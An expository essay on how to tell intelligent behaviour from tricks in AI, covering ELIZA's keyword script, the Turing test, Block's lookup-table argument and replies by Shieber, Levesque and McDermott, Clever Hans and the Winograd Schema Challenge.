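# What separates intelligent behaviour from tricks in AI systems

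## What does it mean to call intelligent behaviour a trick?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do what people use intelligence for, such as answering questions or holding a conversation. When such a machine succeeds, observers often disagree about whether its behaviour is intelligent or produced by a trick. A trick is a method that gives the right output on the cases tested without the ability the test was meant to reveal. For example, a student who has memorised last year's answers and happens to get last year's paper passes by a trick. The student's answers are all correct, so the objection is to the mechanism, the internal process that turned questions into answers, and to what would have happened with a different paper.

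### How ELIZA keeps a conversation going

The standard example in AI is ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English, replying roughly as a psychotherapist would (Weizenbaum, 1966). It worked from a script of keywords with ranks, templates and ready-made replies. The program scanned the user's sentence for the keyword with the highest rank and swapped pronouns, so that "my" became "your" and "me" became "you". It then found a template that fit the sentence and copied part of the sentence into that template's reply. Weizenbaum compared this to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days", catches only "I am", and asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. The foreigner can ask this without knowing what "unhappy" means.

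In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program drops "Well" because no keyword comes before the comma. "My" is the highest-ranked keyword in what remains, so the program replies with "your" followed by the rest of the sentence with its pronouns swapped: "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". Whenever "my" is the top keyword, the program also stores a reworded copy of the sentence for later use.

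Later, the user types "My father is afraid of everybody." Both "my" and "everybody" are keywords of rank 2, so the program uses "my", which comes first. The script marks "father" as a family word and has four replies for "my" followed by a family word, which the program uses in rotation. Earlier remarks about the user's mother and father have used up three of them, so ELIZA prints the fourth, "WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR FATHER". The user answers "Bullies." That sentence contains no keyword, so the program takes the oldest entry from its store and prints a question asking whether that has anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend made the user come here. If the store had been empty, it would have printed a stock reply such as "PLEASE GO ON".

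The word "bullies" played no part in producing the question about the boyfriend. The script would have produced the same question if the user had typed "Bicycles", even though it looks like a therapist's insight connecting a frightened father, bullies and an overbearing boyfriend. Elsewhere in the sample conversation, "My mother takes care of me" draws the sensible reply "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU". If the user had typed "My father likes you" at that point, the same rules would have produced "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY LIKES I", because the script turns every "you" into "I" whatever its place in the sentence.

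Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role because it hides such gaps. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. The user supplies the knowledge and reasoning that the program lacks. Some of Weizenbaum's subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, although the largest script he had tried had only about fifty keywords. He acknowledged that the script contains a little information about the world. For instance, the program responds to "everybody" by asking for a particular person, because Weizenbaum had observed that people who speak of everybody usually have someone in mind and wrote this into the rules.

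Weizenbaum published ELIZA's rules so that readers would stop being impressed, since he believed a program loses its magic once someone explains it. Readers can check his explanation against the original code, which a team found in his archives and ran again, as *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes. Weizenbaum proposed that drawing valid conclusions from what one has heard is a better test of understanding than keeping up a conversation. ELIZA could not do that because it discarded nearly everything the user typed.

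### Turing's test and the fallible judge

Weizenbaum called his subjects' reaction a striking form of Turing's test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. He argued that defining "machine" and "think" by ordinary usage would leave the answer to an opinion poll. His replacement question was based on a game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator's questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator tell them apart. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

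The Turing test is behavioural, meaning that it considers only what a system does, not how it does it. People often quote a pass mark of fooling the interrogator 30% of the time in five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this figure comes from a separate prediction Turing made about computers around the year 2000, and that the test's criterion is the comparison with the human players.

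Turing compared the imitation game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, a witness who has written a sonnet is asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". A machine that played a recording of someone reading a sonnet would be an "easy contrivance", but Turing doubted that anyone would say the same of a machine that kept giving good answers to follow-up questions. ELIZA's users did not meet the conditions of Turing's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* stresses that the interrogator knows one of the two players is a machine, and that the machine has to survive this questioning over many trials.

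Even so, the verdict rests on a human judge, who may accept a machine that is not intelligent or reject one that is. Turing called the objection that the test could reject an intelligent machine "a very strong one". A man who pretended to be a calculating machine would soon give himself away by slow and faulty arithmetic, yet nobody would conclude that he cannot think. To win the game, a machine may have to hide what it can do. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Juanita Bawagan (2021) reports in *Physics World* that Steve Worswick, who wrote the chatbot Kuki, did much the same for competitions. He gave the program pauses, typing errors and vague answers, because a prompt and exact figure for the population of Norway would have given it away. A system's performance under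 particular test conditions can therefore differ from its competence, which is what it is able to do. Turing's partial answer was that the objection does not matter if a machine can play the game well. He treated success as good grounds for crediting a machine with intelligence, but not as a requirement.

Mistaking an unintelligent program for an intelligent one does more damage to the Turing test than the opposite mistake. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block recalled that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. Block argued that if such a simple program could have this effect, a more complex but equally unintelligent one might fool almost any judge. How easily people are fooled depends on how suspicious they are and how much they know about machines, and it would be odd for a machine's ability to think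 to depend on the same things.

Experiments with language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, support Block's point about the influence of the conditions. Wellyanto and colleagues cite work by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human in 73% of games when it had been given a persona to play. With the best instructions the experimenters found for it, the older GPT-4 was taken for a human in 49.7% of games. Yet when Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran the three-player game with GPT-4 and no time limit, only one participant mistook the model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin suspects that shorter games explain the earlier successes. The length of a game and the wording of a prompt change the score a great deal, but neither shows whether the model understands anything. In UC San Diego's *AI can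 seem more human than real humans*, Jones attributes the best models' success to their ability to match people's tone, directness, humour and fallibility. A judge may reasonably use those signs to identify the human, but they are weak evidence of reasoning.

### Levesque's dilemma

In *On Our Best Behaviour*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2014) asks what to conclude when tricks that seem to have little to do with intelligence as we imagine it produce a good imitation of intelligent behaviour. One possibility is that our intuitions are wrong, and intelligence is just a collection of such tricks, in people as well as machines. Another is that our intuitions are sound and behaviour is too weak a test of intelligence, as many philosophers have held.

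Levesque rejects both. He thinks a science of AI should study intelligent behaviour itself rather than its semblance, including what the behaviour depends on and how a system can achieve it. Because his subject is still behaviour, he does not need a hidden ingredient that has no effect on what a system does. But he does not think impressing a judge is enough to show intelligence. According to Bawagan, he objects that Turing's test makes deception the goal and so draws researchers towards shortcuts that produce convincing behaviour. Levesque preferred questions that would be hard to answer with such shortcuts, including the pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas.

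His second item, what the behaviour depends on, is the useful one for telling a trick from an ability. ELIZA asked about the boyfriend because an earlier sentence contained "my" and the latest one contained no keyword, regardless of what either sentence meant. You can check this by reading the script, or by typing "Bicycles" and looking at the reply.

### Three ways to tell whether a number is even

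We can see the difference between intelligent behaviour and a trick in a much simpler task than conversation. Suppose a machine must say whether a whole number is odd or even, and consider three mechanisms it could use.

A lookup table is a stored list of inputs, each paired with its output, with nothing worked out at the time of the question. This one lists every number from 1 to 999 beside the word "odd" or "even". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that works on some range of cases and fails outside it. Here the rule is to answer "even" if the last digit is 2, 4, 6 or 8, and "odd" otherwise. Its author forgot about zero. A general algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of the relevant kind, however large, and dividing by two and checking for a remainder is one. The share of right answers depends on which numbers the tester picks:

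| Mechanism | Numbers 1 to 9 | Numbers 1 to 999 | Six-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100% | 100% | none |
| Heuristic | 100% | about 90% | 90% |
| General algorithm | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tester who tries only single digits cannot tell the three apart. A tester who goes up to 999 will rank the table above the heuristic, although the table is useless from 1,000 onwards and the heuristic still scores 90% however large the numbers get. So a higher score does not always mean a more general mechanism. A machine can also get full marks with none of the three if the test happens to alternate odd and even numbers, because it can answer "odd, even, odd, even" without reading them. Researchers call such a flaw a shortcut, meaning an unintended regularity in a test or its training data that lets a system answer correctly for the wrong reason.

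A method that takes little computation isn't necessarily a trick. With the missing zero restored, the heuristic is correct for every whole number in ordinary notation, although it looks only at the last digit. It works because ten is even, so the tens, hundreds and thousands never affect whether a number is even. In base three, which is odd, the rule can fail. The numeral 11 stands for four there, but the rule classifies it as odd because it ends in 1. Dividing by two works in any notation. A mechanism is general over some range of cases, so anyone who calls one general, or calls it a trick, needs to say which range they mean.

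### Language models

People can read ELIZA's rules and the 350,000 or more that Worswick wrote for Kuki. A language model, by contrast, is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculations, that developers train to predict text. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* summarises this as learning statistical patterns in human language to predict the next word. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the network's numerical settings so that the word that actually came next would have had a higher probability. Training repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

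In a trained network, nobody writes down a rule for telling odd numbers from even ones, or for answering a remark about somebody's father. Training adjusts the network's settings according to its output alone, so it can produce something like a table, a heuristic or a general algorithm, whichever lowers the error. One network may contain all three for different tasks. Turing foresaw machines of this sort, and he wanted his imitation game to admit a machine whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how it operates because they had used a largely experimental method.

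That leaves two ways to find out what a model's behaviour depends on. One is to test for generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on cases that differ from those the system was built or trained on. One question about a number above 999 is enough to test the table of odd and even numbers. Language models are harder to test because their training text is so large that testers often do not know which questions it already answers. The other is interpretability, the closest equivalent to reading ELIZA's script, which studies what a trained network computes by examining and altering its internal activity.

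### What the dispute is about

People who argue about whether a behaviour is a trick are often answering different questions. One is whether the system really does the thing or only seems to do it with an observer's help. A pocket calculator's sums are right whoever reads them, but the link between the bullies and the boyfriend existed only in the mind of ELIZA's user. Another question is whether the mechanism behind the behaviour is general. Whether the system is conscious is a separate question, which this discussion can leave aside, as Turing thought he could for his game.

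Real behaviour and a general mechanism do not always go together. The table of odd and even numbers gives real answers, all of them correct up to 999, but it has no general method behind them. A machine that can add any two numbers has a general method, even if it prints the wrong sum, 105621, to pass for a person.

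## Could a machine behave intelligently in every case and still have no intelligence?

The table of odd and even numbers fails at 1,000, the first number it leaves out. Block imagined a table that left nothing out and had a sensible reply to anything a judge might say throughout a conversation. He thought that a machine using this table would still have no intelligence. In his view, which he called psychologism, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Psychologism therefore allows for two systems that would behave alike in every possible situation, even though only one of them is intelligent.

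### The machine that searches stored conversations

Block was arguing against behaviourism, the view that to have a mental quality is to behave, or be ready to behave, in certain ways. He began by giving the behaviourist the best definition of intelligence he could find. If intelligence were defined as passing the Turing test, the test could never be wrong. Defining it as a disposition to pass would exclude paralysed people, and clever people who choose to act stupid. Block therefore defined it as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He doubted that anyone could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence, but he let the behaviourist assume it was possible.

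His argument against this definition has five steps:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything, then whatever has that capacity is intelligent.
2. Only a finite number of conversations are short enough to type in an hour, so the number in which one party's replies are all sensible is finite too.
3. A very large team with enough time could in principle list all the sensible conversations, and a simple machine could store the list and take its replies from it.
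4. That machine would respond sensibly to anything a judge typed during the hour, so it has the capacity.
5. The machine has no intelligence.

It follows that the capacity is not the same thing as intelligence, and that how a system produces its behaviour matters.

The machine works as follows. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C in that order, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what one particular person would say, and Block suggested an Aunt Bertha. He also described a more economical version that stores a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. Claude Shannon and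 John McCarthy had sketched a machine of this kind in 1956, as the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006) notes in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*

The first four steps are hard to dispute as claims about what is conceivable, so the argument depends on the fifth. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He used the example of a pun to answer the objection that the same is true of every program. If his machine prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it as a reply to that very conversation and deserves the credit. If the programmers had instead given a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its answers would be its own, just as a child's are, however much the parents contributed.

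The argument also applies to robots that respond to what they see, not just to machines that converse by typing. Block imagined Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and pass on a series of pictures made of black and white dots. A grid of dots allows only a finite number of pictures, and so only a finite number of sequences in a given time. Programmers could in principle choose a response to each sequence and install the list in a robot, which would then act as intelligently as a person in every possible situation.

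### Redefinition and chauvinism

We normally judge people's intelligence by what they say and do, so Block expected the complaint that he had given the word "intelligence" a new meaning. He answered with a story about chess, which the philosopher Georges Rey had told him was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then copies the second's reply against the first, and so on. In effect, the grandmasters are playing each other. People who learn this stop treating the games as evidence of Jones's intelligence, without changing what they mean by the word.

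Block needed to show that even the whole of a system's possible behaviour can mislead, but Jones's behaviour could give him away. He plays the same game twice with the colours reversed, and he would have no moves to copy if one of the grandmasters left. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) treats the case as a weakness of simultaneous tests, since a person who faces two examiners at once can pass messages between them. Separate games would expose Jones. A behaviourist can therefore accept the story as a warning about small samples of behaviour, which leaves the string machine as Block's only support for his broader claim.

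Another complaint was that psychologism is chauvinist, meaning that it refuses to call a system intelligent because it works differently from people. Block agreed that such a refusal would be wrong. Humans might trade with Martians for years, read their journals and enjoy their films, and then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles. That discovery would not be a reason to conclude that the Martians had been unintelligent all along. Psychologism requires only that at least one way of working, such as searching a stored list, is not enough for intelligence, so intelligent systems can still work in different ways.

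According to Block, the search lacks "richness" of information processing. He suggested that richness might have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, but admitted that he could not say much more. He did not think he had to, because if a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a better one. This is a fair defence of a counterexample, but it leaves a large gap, because Block gave no way to judge machines that, unlike his, do work something out.

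The gap caused a problem in his own paper. In a footnote, Block granted that the programmers are not essential: a string machine that arose by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. Yet he also suggested that a robot would arguably be unintelligent if it calculated the paths of all the particles in your body to do what you would do. That processing is far from elementary. He thought the same of a robot that worked from a description of your psychology, though Shieber reports that Block later said this last claim went too far.

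### How large the table would be

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^4 choices for each word in a string, so the number of possible 100-word strings is (10^4)^100, or 10^400. A person can speak 100 words in about half a minute. Astronomers usually put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10^80.

Most of those strings are nonsense, which Block excluded from his own estimate. He used the psychologist George Miller's figure of 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences, assumed quite arbitrarily that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for the hour. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations. The tree version is smaller because only the judge's 50 sentences create new branches, but it still needs (10^15)^50, or 10^750.

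The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a more detailed count in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He limited the judge to 500 characters a turn, which allows about 7 × 10^988 different inputs. He then required the judge to use mainly words from a list of 10,000, with a small allowance for names and punctuation, which reduced the number to about 10^367 per turn. An hour of 50 turns needs (10^367)^50, or 10^18,350, positions in the tree. McDermott printed 10^17,500, but this error doesn't affect his argument.

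Shieber calculated the most information the universe could store. He assumed that one bit, a single yes or no, needs a region at least about 10^-35 metres across, because packing information more tightly would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. At that density, the observable universe could hold about 10^184 bits.

| What the table covers | Entries needed |
|---|---|
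| Every string of 100 words from a list of 10,000 | 10^400 |
| An hour's conversation, Block's figures, stored as strings | 10^1500 |
| The same hour, stored as a tree | 10^750 |
| An hour's conversation, McDermott's figures | about 10^18,350 |
| For comparison: storage in the observable universe | about 10^184 bits |

Block had raised this objection himself. He replied that a definition has to hold in every conceivable case, so a conceivable machine can refute one even if nobody could build it. He also thought physics might permit the machine. If matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible, creatures the size of electrons could record the tapes in a space no bigger than a head. Shieber answers that physics now rules this out. Work on quantum gravity shows that the surface area of a region limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. This work also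 lowers the figure for the universe to about 10^120 bits. Block can then claim only that the machine is logically possible.

### Adding long lists of numbers by table

Nobody can describe a complete set of rules for conversation, so it is hard to say how a machine could converse without an impossible table. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque moved the question to arithmetic. He was answering John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man follows a book to reply to Chinese messages he doesn't understand. In Levesque's version, a man who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the totals.

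Book A is a table. The man turns to the chapter that matches the first number, then to the section that matches the second, and so on through twenty levels until he reaches the total. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that the man is not adding. But each number has 10^10 possible values, so the book needs (10^10)^20, or 10^200, entries. Levesque compares this with 10^100 atoms in the universe, which is well above the usual estimate, but his conclusion does not depend on that figure. Even at one bit per entry, Book A would exceed Shieber's limit of 10^184 bits, and a twelve-digit total takes about 40 bits. Storing only some of the totals would not help, because a book with 10^20 of them would have a 1 in 10^180 chance of containing an entry for a randomly chosen list.

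Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits, with instructions for using it column by column and carrying. To add 7 to 58, the man looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15. He writes down the 5 and carries the 1, then looks up 1 with the 5 from 58 and finds 6, which gives him 65. The instructions need not mention addition. Levesque holds that a man who memorises this book has learnt to add, whether or not he realises it.

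Book B contains a table too, so Levesque varied the size of the table to see what makes the difference. In Book C, a device stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. That takes 10^20 entries, which is enormous but physically possible. The man uses the device to add the twenty numbers one after another, with a rule for carrying, and Levesque counts this as adding. It is ordinary column addition with 10^10 different digits instead of ten. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the same device would give the answer in one step, and Levesque would say that the man could not add. The procedure for twenty numbers extends to longer lists and longer numbers with hardly any change, whereas a single lookup doesn't show how to add even a third number.

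Levesque goes on to argue that no other trick could replace Book A. If the table is too big, the only alternative he sees is to break the numbers into parts, work on those and combine the results, and he would call any such procedure addition. This argument is persuasive for sums, where one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. He then reasons that unrestricted conversation must be even harder to fake, because it is far more complicated than adding. That step is weaker, because a remark has many acceptable replies, while a sum has only one answer. The number of possible inputs limits tables, but not rules of thumb that treat millions of inputs alike. ELIZA, for example, could answer an unlimited number of different sentences with "PLEASE GO ON". Such replies would soon become unconvincing in the long, unrestricted conversations Levesque has in mind, but that is because they are bad replies,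 not because the program runs out of storage.

### How long a memorising machine could last

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible. He asks whether a judge could tell from behaviour alone that a machine is not using a table. He borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions, with a small and known chance of error.

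In one example, Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines differ in structure, and Victoria has no practical way to check. She secretly picks one of the networks at random, scrambles its layout and asks Peter which one it was. If the networks differ, he can answer correctly every time. If they have the same structure, the scrambled copy contains no clue, and he will be wrong about half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers Victoria has good reason to believe him.

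Shieber treats a series of Turing tests in the same way. Suppose that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge tries k sequences, chosen at random, and passes the machine if it responds sensibly to more than three quarters of them. The probability of passing a machine that lacks the capacity is then less than e^(−k/16), where e is about 2.718. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. For 300 sequences Shieber gives 1 in 10^10, but his formula gives about 1 in 10^8, and reaching his figure would take about 370 sequences. This error does not affect his main point that the risk of wrongly passing a machine shrinks exponentially as the number of sequences grows.

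The assumption of random choice is a more serious problem. The formula applies only if the judge draws evenly from everything that anyone could type, but real judges tend to ask the usual questions. A machine with good answers to those could satisfy the judges and fail on almost everything else. Shieber discusses an extreme case, the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the program is known to handle well. The transcript impresses outsiders, who can't tell how the questioner chose the topics. Shieber therefore thinks that a Turing test can convince only the person who asks the questions.

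If a machine does have the general capacity, and owes it to a table, the table must cover a fixed share of all possible conversations. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so any given amount of storage soon runs out. The mathematical supplement to a later paper by Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, gives the longest test that a memorising machine could pass:

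t = log₂(αr³) / (kβ)

Here r is the machine's radius and α is its storage density, adjusted for the shape of a sphere, so αr³ is the number of bits it can store. The logarithm to base 2 turns this into the number of bits of conversation that the table can cover. β is the rate at which speech carries information. English carries about 5 bits a word, because much of what people say is predictable, and at 200 words a minute that makes 16.7 bits a second. In this formula k is no longer a number of tests. It allows for the time that signals take to cross the machine, and it equals 1 in these results:

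| Memorising machine | Longest test |
|---|---|
| As large as the observable universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 seconds |
| As large as it can be if signals have to arrive in time | 27.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, at the highest conceivable density | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The times are short because the length of the conversation grows only with the logarithm of the storage. Doubling the storage adds one bit of conversation, or 0.06 seconds, and a universe ten times as old would add about 0.6 seconds. The limit is arguably longer, since only the judge's words create branches in the tree. If the machine talked for half of the time, the whole conversation could last about twice as long, which is still roughly a minute. A judge who talks with a machine for five minutes on topics the judge chooses can therefore be sure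 that it is not reading from a complete table.

Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument against the Turing test, and he leaves open whether some other argument against it succeeds.

### Efficiency as part of the definition

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested to Block that behaviourists could repair their definition by adding a condition on resources, so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the search the task requires. Block replied that anyone who adds this condition has accepted psychologism, because the condition concerns what goes on inside the machine. He also thought it ambiguous. If the explosion must never come, people may fail the condition, since our minds may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some variant of his machine might qualify.

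Shieber's calculation deals with the second possibility for a pure table, because a table can postpone the explosion for only about half a minute. He agrees with Block that the condition is internal, but argues that a judge can find out from behaviour whether a machine meets it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, examines the same contrast using complexity theory, the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. A task of size n = 100 takes 10,000 steps if the number of steps is n², but about 10^30 if it is 2^n. Aaronson uses the lookup table against people who hold that no computer could ever pass the Turing test. Because a finite table would pass, they have to argue that passing would take impossible amounts of time or memory, rather than that it is uncomputable. He sees no compelling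 evidence that it would take such amounts.

Aaronson also considers a reply that several writers have made to Searle. They argue that a compact program that passed the Turing test would be nothing like a lookup table, because we could explain its compactness only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson declines to endorse this argument, but he finds it extremely interesting because it would make the difference between polynomial and exponential growth a difference between having a mind and lacking one.

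Block's caution seems right, since small size alone is very weak evidence of intelligence. ELIZA and thermostats are small too. Size becomes informative when a small program also succeeds over a vast range of cases, because it cannot have stored all the answers and must produce them some other way. Measures of intelligence based on compression start from a similar idea. But ruling out stored answers falls far short of describing intelligence, and Block would have needed the account of richness he did not give to complete the description.

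### A table made from a mind

McDermott defends the table itself. He thinks people dismiss it because they picture the tiny lookup program and forget about the table. He proposes three ground rules for discussing the example.

His first rule is that the table must be exhaustive. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat the name. A true table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Michio, Fred and every other name. A programmer would rather store the name in memory and use one branch for all of them, but the machine would then be doing more than looking up replies. Block had speculated that a hybrid of a few trees and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people in a Turing test. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how to shrink the table significantly without solving the difficult problems of AI research.

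The second rule excludes tables that actors made by acting out every conversation. If one actor sat at the keyboard and answered as Aunt Bertha, everyone would call it cheating. It would still be cheating if a huge crowd of actors recorded an answer to each possible next remark and the machine played back the one that fitted, or if the crowd worked two or three remarks ahead. Recording the entire hour in advance only lengthens the delay between the actors' answers and their playback. McDermott concludes that such a table is a channel for the actors' minds, so it cannot count as a machine passing the test.

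Under the third rule, everyone must allow that a computer model might reproduce human thought, apart from conscious experience. If none could, McDermott sees little left to discuss, because Turing's question was about computers.

Under these rules, the table can have a different origin. A model of Aunt Bertha that runs for only an hour passes through a finite number of states, so software could automatically rewrite it as a table with exactly the same behaviour, just as software already rewrites programs to make them run faster. McDermott argues that if we credit the original model with beliefs and intelligence, we should credit the rewritten version with them too. At the least, we can't dismiss that possibility without argument.

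A comparison with addition shows where this argument can be challenged. Someone could produce Levesque's Book A by applying Book B to every possible list and writing down the totals. The man who uses Book A would still not be adding, because whoever wrote the book did all the adding. Rewriting a program as a table preserves its answer to each question, but Block and the behaviourists disagree about whether it also preserves intelligence, so McDermott needs a further argument. McDermott does expose a weakness in Block's fifth step, however. Block calls the processing elementary because he counts only what happens during the conversation, and he never explains why the work of making the table should not count.

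### Is the fault in the machine's behaviour?

In 2005 the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that Block's machine has no intelligence but denied that its internal processing is the reason. He argued that it lacks intelligence because of how it behaves with language, and that the example therefore supports a form of behaviourism.

The machine would behave differently from a person in several ways. It could not discuss this morning's news, but Block answered that a castaway who has heard nothing for twenty-five years can still be intelligent. The machine would also have nothing to say once its hour was over, whereas a person could go on. Block pointed out that people stop too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. A critic might say that people could continue indefinitely if they never tired, died or ran out of memory. Block replied that spelling this out requires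 describing the mechanisms of memory, motivation and language, and behaviourists wanted to avoid talking about such inner workings. McDermott adds that if judges could compare notes, they might notice that the same table was behind all their conversations.

Ben-Yami has a reasonable case against the machine at the keyboard. Block's best answer is the robot, whose table covers everything that could reach its senses. That table would have to cover every way an hour could physically unfold. If a jet might fly overhead, the robot would need a response to the noise, and McDermott suspects that a complete list might have to cover the possible positions of all the atoms within a light-hour. Block can remove any behavioural difference a critic finds, but each time the table grows and the example becomes less like anything that could exist.

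### Definition and evidence

Block's argument shows that intelligence can't be defined by behaviour. If his machine is conceivable and has no intelligence, then intelligence is different from the capacity to respond sensibly, whatever the size of the table. McDermott is prepared to deny that the machine is unintelligent, while Ben-Yami denied that its processing is the reason. Both replies still have to account for the ordinary distinction between working out an answer and finding it already written down. Levesque's man hands back the same totals with Book A and Book B, but he works them out with one book and looks them up in the other.

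Evidence can be good without being conclusive. Footprints on a beach are good evidence that someone walked there, even though waves could conceivably have made them. Success in Turing's game can likewise be evidence of intelligence. Block's argument doesn't undermine this, because no machine in our universe could use his lookup table for more than about a minute.

The arithmetic rules out the complete table, but not a machine that stores replies to the things people usually say and handles the rest with rules of thumb, like the hybrid that Block mentioned in passing. Such a machine would only have to cope with the questions its testers chose, rather than respond sensibly to half of everything that anyone could type.

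## How do unintelligent methods pass tests of intelligence?

A system that only has to answer the questions its testers choose has a further advantage if the testers give away the answers. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who seemed to add, read, name musical notes and work out the day of the week for a given date. He answered mostly by tapping a front foot. His owner, von Osten, had taught him much as one would teach a child. Hans also answered when von Osten was absent, so a hoax seemed unlikely. In September 1904 the psychologist Carl Stumpf, who had examined Hans with colleagues, told a newspaper that they had found no tricks "of the traditional sort".

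### The questioner who did not know the answer

Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the experiments that followed. Pfungst reasoned that if Hans could think, he would not need anyone present to know the answer. To test reading, Pfungst showed Hans numbers on cards that nobody present could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. Pfungst alternated these trials with trials in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame the failures on tiredness.

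| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number from a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | every time | never |

Hans evidently depended on something the questioner did, so Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders to find out which sense he was using. Hans got 89% of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the difference.

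Pfungst had first used smaller blinders, and in 39 of those 108 trials he could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of these right, but only 24% of the 25 trials in which the questioner was certainly out of sight. Anyone who counted both groups as blindfolded would have found Hans right in more than half of the 64 trials and concluded that he did not need to see the questioner. A Berlin newspaper reported that he still answered correctly in blinders.

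Pfungst found the cue by watching the questioners. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unintentionally raised their heads a tiny amount, and he stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose and could make Hans give any answer he chose. Hans had a real ability to detect movements so small that onlookers missed them, and it was a trick only as a way of doing arithmetic.

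### A test designed against tricks

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern tried to remove such cues in advance with the pronoun puzzles in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. In one example, a trophy "doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the contestant has to say whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. The answer is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. A contestant receives one sentence from each such pair, chosen at random. Any rule that ignores the word that changes, such as picking the noun nearest to the pronoun, gives the same answer for both sentences, so on average it is right half the time.

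The designers also rejected pairs in which the special word gives the answer away. They would not use "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative, because pills cannot be pregnant. In a sentence about a racing car that zoomed past a school bus, they changed the racing car to a delivery truck, because people already associate racing cars with speed. They expected that, with these precautions, a huge collection of text would help a program very little. They thought a program would have to use background knowledge about the situation, which we informally call thinking.

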